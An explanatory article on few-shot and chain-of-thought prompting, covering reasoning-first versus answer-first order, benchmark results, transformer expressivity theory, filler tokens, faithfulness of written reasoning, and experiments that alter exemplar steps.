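# Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting: effects on reasoning text and on answer accuracy

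## What do few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts ask a model to do?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the text a user gives it to continue is called the prompt. The same question can get quite different continuations depending on the surrounding text. A few-shot prompt places a few solved examples, or exemplars, before the question. A chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write intermediate steps, through an instruction, exemplars that contain steps, or both. The output then usually has two parts: a final answer, which is right or wrong, and reasoning text, which is whatever the model writes to work out or justify that answer. A prompt can change either part without changing the other. The order of the two parts matters a great deal because of how the model produces text.

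### One token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe generation as a loop. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In their example, the text starts as "So long and thanks for". The program adds "all", runs the model again, and then picks "the" from the new distribution. The model takes all the tokens in the text as input, whether the user wrote them or the model generated them.

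For a prompt $x$ and an output of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". Only the prompt and earlier tokens appear to its right, so text the model writes can change its answer only if it comes before the answer.

Ordinary generation keeps each token as it is produced, so an explanation written after the answer cannot affect that answer. Later text can have an effect when a procedure considers complete outputs before choosing one. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) discusses power sampling, which favours outputs that are probable as a whole. If an output gives its answer first, power sampling could select that answer partly because a probable explanation follows it.

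### One problem, four prompts

A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now? A second problem, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, serves as an exemplar. Both problems come from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Four prompts for the apple problem follow.

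| Prompt | Before the apple problem | After the apple problem | What the prompt invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct | Nothing | "The answer is" | A number |
| Few-shot, answers only | The tennis-ball problem and "The answer is 11." | Nothing | A number, in the same phrase |
| Zero-shot, step by step | Nothing | "Let's think step by step." | Steps, then a number |
| Few-shot, worked steps | The tennis-ball problem, its working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11) and the answer | Nothing | Similar working, then a number in the same phrase |

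Wei and colleagues show what happened with the two few-shot versions. After the answers-only exemplar the model gave 27. After the exemplar with working, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6, and gave 9. (This is an illustration that they chose to make the point, so it is worth little as evidence.)

A few-shot prompt with worked steps differs from a direct zero-shot prompt in both its exemplars and its steps, so comparing only those two, as people often do, doesn't justify crediting the whole difference to reasoning. The two middle prompts in the table each add only one of these. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports results for all four prompts on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The model got 17.7% right with the direct question, 33.8% with eight exemplars that gave only answers, 78.7% with the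 step-by-step instruction and no exemplars, and 93.0% with eight exemplars that included worked steps. Adding only the step-by-step instruction therefore raised accuracy by 61 points, while adding only exemplars raised it by 16. These gains need not be the same on other tasks, and certainly not with current models.

Even one exemplar shows the model both a solved problem and the form that the output should take, down to the closing phrase. Kojima and colleagues had no exemplars to set the form of the answer in their step-by-step condition, so they called the model twice. The first call produced the steps. The second gave the model the question and those steps, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in the number.

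### Where the methods came from

Few-shot prompting became a standard method with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model with no exemplars, with one, and with as many as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100. Before that, the usual way to adapt a model to a new task was fine-tuning, further training on thousands of labelled examples. Exemplars in a prompt don't change the parameters. Brown and colleagues call this way of adapting a model "in-context learning", and they left open whether the model learns a new task from the exemplars or only recognises one from training.

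Brown and colleagues used pairs of input and output as few-shot exemplars. Wei and colleagues kept the few-shot format but added a chain of thought between the input and output of each exemplar. They wrote eight such exemplars by hand and used them for nearly all of their arithmetic benchmarks. Kojima and colleagues then removed the exemplars and prompted the model to reason in steps with a single instruction, which they used for every task.

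Wei and colleagues also explain why they did not just call the steps an "explanation" or a "solution": those typically come after the answer.

### Reasoning first or answer first

Let $x$ be the question, $r$ the reasoning text and $a$ the final answer, and let $E$ stand for the exemplars and instructions that accompany the question. In reasoning-first order the model samples

$$r \sim p(r \mid E, x), \qquad \text{then} \qquad a \sim p(a \mid E, x, r).$$

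In answer-first order it samples

$$a \sim p(a \mid E, x), \qquad \text{then} \qquad r \sim p(r \mid E, x, a).$$

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call these explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. When the discussion doesn't concern the exemplars, $E$ can be treated as part of $x$ and left out of the notation.

In reasoning-first order, the chance of a given answer is an average over all the reasoning texts that the model might have written, each weighted by how likely it was:

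$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

If, for example, a model sets up the arithmetic in the apple problem correctly 80% of the time and then gives the correct answer, 9, with probability 0.99, and otherwise writes muddled working and answers 9 with probability 0.1, its accuracy on the question is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 81%. A prompt can raise that figure by making good working more likely, or by making the model more likely to reach the correct answer from the working it has. Neither method works when the model answers first, because the justification it writes afterwards can't affect the answer.

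The exemplars $E$ stand to the right of the bar in both orders, so they can affect the answer in either case. If each exemplar gives an answer and then an explanation, the model writes its own explanation too late to affect its answer, and any gain in accuracy has to come from the exemplars. Ye and Durrett found such a gain with text-davinci-002 on a synthetic reading task. Accuracy was 72.0% when the exemplars had only answers, 81.1% when an explanation followed each answer, and 86.9% when the explanation came first. On their other two datasets, the answer-first explanations made almost no difference to that model's accuracy. When Wei and colleagues moved the chain of thought after the answer on grade-school maths problems, accuracy stayed close to the answers-only baseline.

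A single sentence in a prompt can determine whether the model is asked for its answer or its reasoning first. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) poses each question twice, once asking for the answer before the reasoning and once for the reverse, and checks whether the two answers agree. They disagree often enough that the paper proposes the comparison as a benchmark of self-consistency.

A prompt can accidentally make a model answer before it reasons. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model answered correctly in all 100 runs of a follow-up check when a ten-line prompt told it to set out the situation and the task before recommending an action. When the same framework was part of a commercial interview coach's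 60-line prompt, which also contained instructions like "Lead with specifics", the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. In one output it opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly reasoned that the car must be at the wash. Jo attributes the failures to answering before reasoning. The scores alone can't establish this, because the two prompts differ in dozens of ways, but that one output is hard to explain otherwise.

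Research on explanations has often used answer-first order deliberately. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) had their models write a label, then "because", then an explanation. The explanations came too late to help the models choose the labels, which matters when interpreting results about explanation quality.

### What reasoning models changed

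A reasoning model has learned in training to write long reasoning before it answers, without being prompted to. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company trained to do this by reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. OpenAI has since deprecated o1, but current reasoning models still reason before they answer. Arzhantsev and colleagues describe them as writing a trace, then a marker that closes it, then the response.

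Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described their training method in more detail in *DeepSeek-R1*. For their first model, R1-Zero, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a format with the reasoning first. It did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning grew much longer. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, they added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning better for human readers but slightly reduced performance.

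A reasoning model reasons before it answers even when a direct zero-shot prompt gives it only the question, so it produces steps with or without "Let's think step by step." To get a direct answer, a user has to turn reasoning off, if the model allows it. Reasoning was off in Jo's runs as a side effect of another setting. Exemplars may not help either, since Guo and colleagues report that few-shot prompts consistently made R1 worse. They recommend describing the problem and the desired output format without exemplars.

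Reasoning models also make it less obvious which text is $r$. The model may write a long trace, give its answer, and then explain that answer to the user. The trace can influence the answer, but the explanation can't because it comes afterward, even though it may be all that the user sees. With o1, OpenAI hid the raw trace and showed a model-written summary. A model may therefore have reasoned first even when its reply opens with the answer, and the visible justification may not be the text that influenced that answer.

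### Four properties of an output

"Good reasoning" can mean at least four things, and an output can have some without the others.

The plainest is a correct answer. Does $a$ match the answer key? For the apple problem, 9 is correct whatever surrounds it.

Another measure is resemblance to a human explanation, which compares $r$ with a reference text that a person wrote. If the reference subtracts 20 from 23 and then adds 6, a text that first adds 6 to get 29 and then subtracts 20 is equally well reasoned but resembles the reference less. A text that copies the reference almost word for word but wrongly ends with 3 + 6 = 8 resembles it very closely.

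Reasoning is sound if the text works as an argument. Ye and Durrett split soundness into factuality (the text states only what the input supports) and consistency (the answer follows from the text), and their examples show that either can fail alone. In one, a model was asked about a manga series that the supplied passage lists as having 24 volumes. It wrote that the series had 64 chapters and answered 64, which is consistent, but the 64 belongs to another series in the passage. In another, a model was asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. It correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808 but answered Atzerodt, although those dates make Johnson older.

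The reasoning $r$ is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to the answer $a$. Suppose the apple problem was in the training data and the model produced 9 from memory, alongside a correct subtraction and addition that played no part. The answer is correct, and the reasoning is sound and resembles a human's, but it is unfaithful because it misdescribes how the model got the answer. Reasoning can also be faithful but unsound, as when a model picks option B because every exemplar's answer was B and gives that as its reason. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that likewise distinguishes a valid argument for the right answer from a description of the model's decision process.

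When a prompt asks for reasoning before the answer, the reasoning text can influence the answer, but the model may still reach the answer in another way. If the answer comes first, the reasoning text cannot have caused it, though it could in principle describe the cause accurately.

Faithfulness is also the hardest of the four to measure. An answer key settles correctness, and a person can check an argument for soundness. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Readers can judge plausibility, meaning how convincing the text is. Marasović and colleagues, for example, had people rate whether explanations justified the answer. GPT-3's explanations averaged about 51 out of 100, against 76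 for human-written ones. Those ratings measure plausibility and don't show how GPT-3 reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of treating it as all or nothing. There was still no direct measurement six years later, when *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) described a set of proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

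## When does step-by-step prompting make answers more accurate?

Writing out steps before the answer helps most on problems where each calculation depends on the one before, such as multi-step arithmetic. It does little for most questions about everyday knowledge, and it makes models worse at some tasks. Direct tests began with two papers from 2022, and most have used models released before 2025.

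### The first results

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, most of which take several steps. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K with eight examples in the prompt. PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the examples showed only the answers and 57% when they also showed the working. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model, called a verifier, that scores candidate solutions.

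The gain from step-by-step prompting depended on the model's size and the type of problem. Models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and were less accurate than when they answered directly. On SingleOp, a set of problems that take a single step, accuracy barely rose or even fell.

Kojima and colleagues found the same pattern without examples in the prompt. The instruction that raised text-davinci-002's MultiArith score by 61 points also raised its GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7%. On two easier arithmetic sets that don't need several steps, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on one and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on the other. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

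The exact wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that the same model got 57.5% on MultiArith with "Let's think" and 78.7% with the full sentence, "Let's think step by step". An automatic search for better wording found a sentence that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way", which raised accuracy to 82.0%.

Some of the accuracy gains reported for step-by-step prompting in 2022 had nothing to do with reasoning. Kojima and colleagues tested the instruction with two phrases for drawing out the final answer, one adapted to the type of question and the other just "The answer is". On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, the instruction seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with the adapted phrase. With the plain phrase, accuracy went from 54.3% to 52.3%. Guessing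 would get about half of these questions right, so a score of 12.7% almost certainly means that the model often failed to give a usable yes or no. On a task about tracking coin flips, the gain was real, but it was 79 points with the adapted phrase and 34 with the plain one. The gain on MultiArith was similar with both phrases.

### Why steps can help

These models are transformers, networks that compute each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in a row before producing a token. Each token the model writes enters the first layer on the next pass, and the model can build on it.

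Suppose five friends each hold a ball of a different colour and keep swapping in pairs. Who has the red ball after 200 swaps? A model that writes down the holder after each swap needs only the last holder and the next swap to work out the new one. A model that has to answer at once could combine the swaps two at a time, then combine those results two at a time, and so on. That takes about eight rounds for 200 swaps, but longer lists need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

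*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much the written steps add to what a transformer can compute depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, $n$.

| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that split into parallel parts (a class called TC⁰) |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more, and they found no concrete problem where it helps |
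| Proportional to $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the ball problem at any length |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. The limits on what transformers can do with few or no steps depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer.

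Their main theorem puts the number of steps, $t(n)$, between two amounts of ordinary computing time:

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in time proportional to $t(n)$. $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens, and the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors. So a transformer can imitate $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing $t$ tokens, using its output as a record of the machine's state and memory. When $t$ is at least as large as $n$, a transformer that writes $t$ tokens can't do much more than $t^2$ steps of work, so a problem that takes more time requires more tokens, however good the model is. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026)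 still starts from these bounds. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without written steps place them inside TC⁰.

The theorems are about which parameters could exist. They don't show that training finds those parameters or that a prompt gets a model to use them. They also concern problems that grow without limit, while a typical GSM8K problem is short. In principle, a large transformer has enough layers for a few additions in a row. The theory alone therefore doesn't explain why text-davinci-002 failed on nearly 90% of GSM8K problems.

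A more mundane explanation probably accounts for most of the improvement there. "23 − 20 = 3" is easy to predict because a model's training data contains many similar sums, while the answer to a new three-step story problem is much harder to predict directly. Writing down the 3 also lets the model read it back later instead of having to hold or recompute it. Suppose a model gets each small step right 97% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It then solves a four-step problem correctly 89% of the time, which is a big improvement if its chance of answering correctly without steps is 20%. With 40 steps at the same error rate, it succeeds only about 30% of the time, so unnecessary steps can reduce accuracy.

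### Extra computation or useful text?

Written steps give a model more passes through its layers before it answers, and they give it useful text to work from. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. In one variant, the exemplars replaced the working with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. Accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as when the exemplars gave only answers. In another variant, the exemplars gave only the equation as working. This didn't help much on GSM8K, but it did help on problems of one or two steps, where the equation is easy to derive from the question. On harder problems, the sentences in the working seem to help the model turn the question into an equation.

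Putting the working after the answer didn't help either, so seeing worked exemplars wasn't enough by itself. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) later ran a similar order test in *ChainLM*, using ChatGPT on GSM8K. Accuracy was 68.69% when the answer came first and 76.80% when the reasoning came first. A gain from reasoning first is expected, but 68.69% is surprisingly high for a model answering multi-step problems without any working. If some of the answer-first outputs included a calculation before the answer, the true gap is larger than the measured 8 points.

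The result with dots left open whether extra computation is useless or those models had never learned to use it. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use it. They trained a small model from scratch, with 34 million parameters and four layers, to tell whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a short row of digits, added without carrying. With lists of 12 items, the model got 66% right when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing on this data, and 100% when it produced a row of dots first.

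This works because the problem splits into parallel parts. The model can add up a different pair of items at each dot, and a later layer can check all the pairs against the remaining items. But every dot is the same, so writing one passes no result back to the bottom layer. Dots therefore add room for parallel work without lengthening the chain of dependent operations. A transformer with a polynomial number of dots is still confined to TC⁰, so dots wouldn't solve the ball problem at every length.

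The model also needed unusual training to use the dots. Half its training examples had to contain a solution written as independent pair sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed around 71% on lists of 14 items. The model failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs when the steps in the written solutions depended on earlier steps, as they usually do in human working. That fits with earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler text.

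More recent models can benefit from filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, with no written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also counted from 1 to 300 after the problem. Dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well, as did repeating the problem five times. The effect appears in models as early as Claude 3 Opus, but it is inconsistent. On generated arithmetic, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gained nothing from counting. Gemini 3 Pro scored 53% without filler, 32% with counting, and 68% with the problem repeated ten times.

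With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems. Reasoning therefore added 45 percentage points, while filler produced a gain of only about 6. Current models do some computation that never appears in the text, but on these problems most of the benefit comes from what the model writes.

*Reading Between the Dots*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, presents more direct evidence that models compute over filler. It tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks such as looking up facts and combining numbers. When the researchers copied a model's stored internal state at the filler positions from one example into another, the model's answer switched to the first example's answer. The filler text was the same in both examples, so the difference had to be in the internal state.

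### Which tasks gain

Step-by-step prompting improves accuracy mainly on symbolic, maths and logic tasks, according to *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024). Many readers had inferred a broader benefit from early papers, which mostly tested arithmetic. The 2024 review covered 110 papers from three conferences that year, with 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step prompts and direct answers. Steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of an object), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, accuracy was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them. Even that small difference may overstate the benefit, since steps use far more computation than a direct answer, and the same computation could be used to generate several direct answers and combine them.

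Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same split. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, but by almost nothing on datasets about commonsense, reading comprehension and everyday physics. Exceptions included StrategyQA, where 10 of the 14 models improved, and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where the published comparisons showed a gain. Adding exemplars made little difference to which tasks gained.

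MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to mathematics. Up to 95% of the gain from step-by-step prompting on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's output. This test is imperfect because whether the output contains an equals sign depends partly on how the model solved the problem after it was prompted. Still, a share that high would be surprising if step-by-step prompting were broadly useful.

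To investigate why maths and logic benefit so much more, Sprague and colleagues divided such problems into planning, which turns the question into a formal description, and execution, which works out the result. In one of their examples, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to find the number that gives 48 when multiplied by 1.2, and the execution is to divide 48 by 1.2 and get 40. They had models write the plan as a short program, or as formal logic for logic problems, and then compared ways to execute it.

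On many datasets, models that had a plan but answered directly got only part of the gain from step-by-step prompting. Working through the plan step by step did much better, especially on maths, and handing it to a Python interpreter or a logic solver usually did better still. So steps mostly help a model carry out and keep track of calculations, and ordinary software is better at that when a problem can be put into code. A commonsense question, such as where on a river you could catch water in a cup on a sunny day, involves very little calculation.

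In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested four open models on nine datasets and also found the largest gains in maths and the smallest in commonsense, but they offer a different explanation based on how difficult the questions were. When they sorted questions by how often models answered them correctly without steps, they found that steps helped a lot with the hardest questions but did little or nothing for the easiest, and sometimes made accuracy on those worse. Most of the maths questions were hard for these models, and most of the commonsense questions were easy.

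Part of that pattern comes from sorting questions by difficulty. Accuracy can hardly fall on questions that models almost always get wrong, or rise on those they almost always get right, so any change of prompt that alters some answers would look most helpful on hard questions. The effect may well be real too, since a model can't gain much on questions it already gets right. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step prompting doesn't help on some hard tasks.

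Chain-of-thought prompting brought no overall gain in abstract reasoning for 2023 models. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) gave models puzzles that required finding a hidden rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. In one set, for instance, the rule might be to swap the first two elements of a list with the next two. GPT-4 got 51.4% of that set right when it answered directly and 47.6% with a chain-of-thought prompt. On a multiple-choice version of Raven's matrices, a visual intelligence test converted to text, it fell from 69.7% to 59.6%. GPT-3.5 improved on some sets, in one case from 12.4% to 21.0%. Working in steps is a good way to apply a rule, but it may not help with finding the rule, which was the hard part of these puzzles.

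### Where steps make answers worse

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where step-by-step prompting would make answers less accurate. They adapted six tasks for language models, all from those that psychologists had already found people do worse on when they have to think aloud.

One task was artificial grammar learning, in which the model gets 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and has to decide whether a new string follows them too. The wrong strings differ from right ones by a single letter. Liu and colleagues made 4,400 questions from 100 grammars. Guessing would get half of them right.

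| Model | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

The small rise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not statistically significant. The paper's most quoted figure is a 36.3-point drop for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Nobody outside OpenAI could turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so Liu and colleagues compared its score on a subset of the questions, 57.7%, with the 94.0% that GPT-4o got when answering directly. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two models, so the 23-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence.

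Step-by-step prompting also hurt performance on two of the other tasks. All six vision models tested got worse at picking out a face they had just seen from a set of similar faces. When models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, step-by-step prompting made them take up to 331% more rounds of practice to get every label right. In both cases, the written reasoning seems to draw the model towards things that are easy to put into words, such as "short brown hair" or a general rule, when the correct answer depends on details that are hard to describe.

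When the reasoning comes first, the chance of a given answer is, in the notation used earlier, $\sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$. If the most likely reasoning text contains a plausible but wrong rule and the model follows it, accuracy can fall below what the model would get by answering directly from $p(a \mid x)$. This happens because the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is also why step-by-step prompting helps in arithmetic.

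On the remaining three tasks, which involved logical inconsistency, spatial intuition and choices with many features to weigh, step-by-step prompting either helped or had mixed effects. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between models and people. Models are trained on a lot of formal logic, for example, and can track many features at once. When people have trouble with a task, it is therefore worth testing step-by-step prompting before relying on it, but the prompting only sometimes makes models less accurate on such tasks.

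### Models that reason by default

A step-by-step prompt can add steps only if the model wouldn't have written them anyway. Such cases were already becoming rare in 2024. Sprague and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps for reasoning problems by default. To get direct answers, the researchers had to tell models to answer immediately, and they checked where in the output the answer appeared.

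Step-by-step instructions are even less necessary with reasoning models, so the useful comparison is now between the same model with its reasoning on and off. The difference can be very large for maths, where Opus 4.5 scored 45% with reasoning off and 90.6% with it on.

On other tasks, results still resemble those in the older studies. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, on tasks that involve individual characters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. Given one exemplar, Qwen did better with reasoning off, at 89.9%. Turning reasoning on or off made almost no difference for Gemma on the four tasks where it was already close to perfect. The paper's explanation is that reasoning makes the format of answers more variable. If that is right, Qwen may have lost some accuracy through formatting rather than faulty reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which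 always reasons, scored above 99% on two of the tasks with four exemplars, so reasoning does not in itself prevent high accuracy.

*BrainBench* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for commonsense questions. Extended reasoning helped when a model had to infer what the speaker wanted beyond the question's literal meaning. It hurt on questions with tricky phrasing and on some about everyday physics, where a model sometimes had the right answer at first and abandoned it after more reasoning.

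Many studies have found that accuracy rises with the length of a model's reasoning, peaks and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews work that attributes the fall to errors that build up from step to step, and that finds the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. That makes sense if a stronger model can safely do more in each step.

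Curves like this can mislead, because models write more on hard questions and also get them wrong more often. Long reasoning could therefore accompany wrong answers without causing any of them. Testing whether length causes errors requires an experiment that changes the length. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) includes one on theory-of-mind tasks, which require working out what other people believe or want. Longer reasoning also went with more failures on these tasks, but limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, so at least some of the harm came from the length itself.

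The same paper found that models often started from the multiple-choice options and looked for a justification for one of them. Models were less likely to be misled by wrong options when they had to work out their own answer before matching it to an option. They reasoned before answering in both cases, but in the second they didn't have the options to work backward from.

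## Do worked examples teach reasoning or only its form?

A worked example might teach a model a method it lacks, as a textbook example teaches long division to a student who has never seen it. Or the model might already know the method, and the example only shows it how to format the output, with steps first and then a number after "The answer is". Either would raise accuracy, so a gain alone doesn't show which happened.

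On school maths, most of the evidence for models released since about 2024 fits the view that worked examples teach only the form of reasoning. Older and weaker models seem to gain more than form from them. Capable models can also benefit when the examples contain information about the task that is not otherwise available to them.

### Damaging one ingredient

To separate the two explanations, researchers damage one feature of the exemplars, such as the correctness of the steps, and measure accuracy again. Showing a wrong method in the right form should destroy the gain if the model was learning its method from the exemplars, but do little harm if it was only picking up the form.

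The natural measure is the share of the gain that survives:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{damaged}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy, and the baseline prompt omits the component being tested. Some papers instead divide $A_{\text{damaged}}$ by $A_{\text{intact}}$, which makes the damage look smaller because both terms include accuracy the model would have had without that component.

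Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested exemplars that contained only an input and its label, with no reasoning. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, 16 exemplars per prompt, and six language models with up to 175 billion parameters. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even exemplars with only wrong labels usually led to higher scores than no exemplars. With every label wrong, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain from exemplars on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

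Other changes to the exemplars lowered scores more. Scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points when Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from unrelated text. They fell by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels and the model had to produce the label itself. So the models relied on the exemplars for the possible labels and the kind of text to expect, and much less for which label went with which input.

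Some of this robustness is less impressive than it looks. Several of the models were hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels couldn't lower their accuracy much. The tasks were also familiar, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and a model that learned to do this in training doesn't need 16 correctly labeled examples.

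### Wrong steps that still work

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, made the reasoning in their exemplars invalid. In one exemplar, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35; the question is how many are left. The correct working adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. Its steps are still about the chocolates and in a sensible order, but they don't solve the problem.

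They also made exemplars with the steps out of order, and others with steps from a different problem, such as one about Patricia's hair. The table shows accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions.

| Working in the exemplars | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Correct | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid, but relevant and in order | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
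| Out of order | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| About a different problem | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

Correct steps mattered for text-davinci-002, though less than most people would have guessed. Wang and colleagues emphasise that invalid steps gave over 80% of the performance of correct ones, which is the ratio of the two scores (39.5 and 48.5). The invalid steps kept 73% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Wang and colleagues also note that the invalid exemplars sometimes did better on individual questions. Of the 196 questions that only one of the two prompts got right, 62 were answered correctly with the invalid prompt and 134 with the correct one.

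In its own reasoning, text-davinci-002 copied the irrelevance of its exemplars but not their bad logic. After invalid exemplars, it almost always reached its correct answers through sound steps, and its reasoning looked no different from what it wrote after correct exemplars. After exemplars about a different problem, it wrote irrelevant reasoning in 15 of the 20 outputs that the researchers checked, often about things like cats and dogs.

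This may be partly because the invalid exemplars had no consistent faulty logic to copy. Each contained a different error, and seven of the eight still ended with the right answer. Exemplars that all contained the same error, such as always adding where subtraction is needed, would be a stricter test of whether a model takes its method from the prompt.

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after further training, which included step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems. PaLM scored about 21 points higher with correct exemplars than with exemplars about a different problem. Flan-PaLM showed no such advantage, so its training seems to have supplied what PaLM was getting from the prompt. But Flan-PaLM still gained about 42 points from exemplars with any working, even irrelevant working, because they led it to write steps before answering. Exemplars that teach only the form of reasoning can therefore help a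 lot when that form puts the reasoning before the answer.

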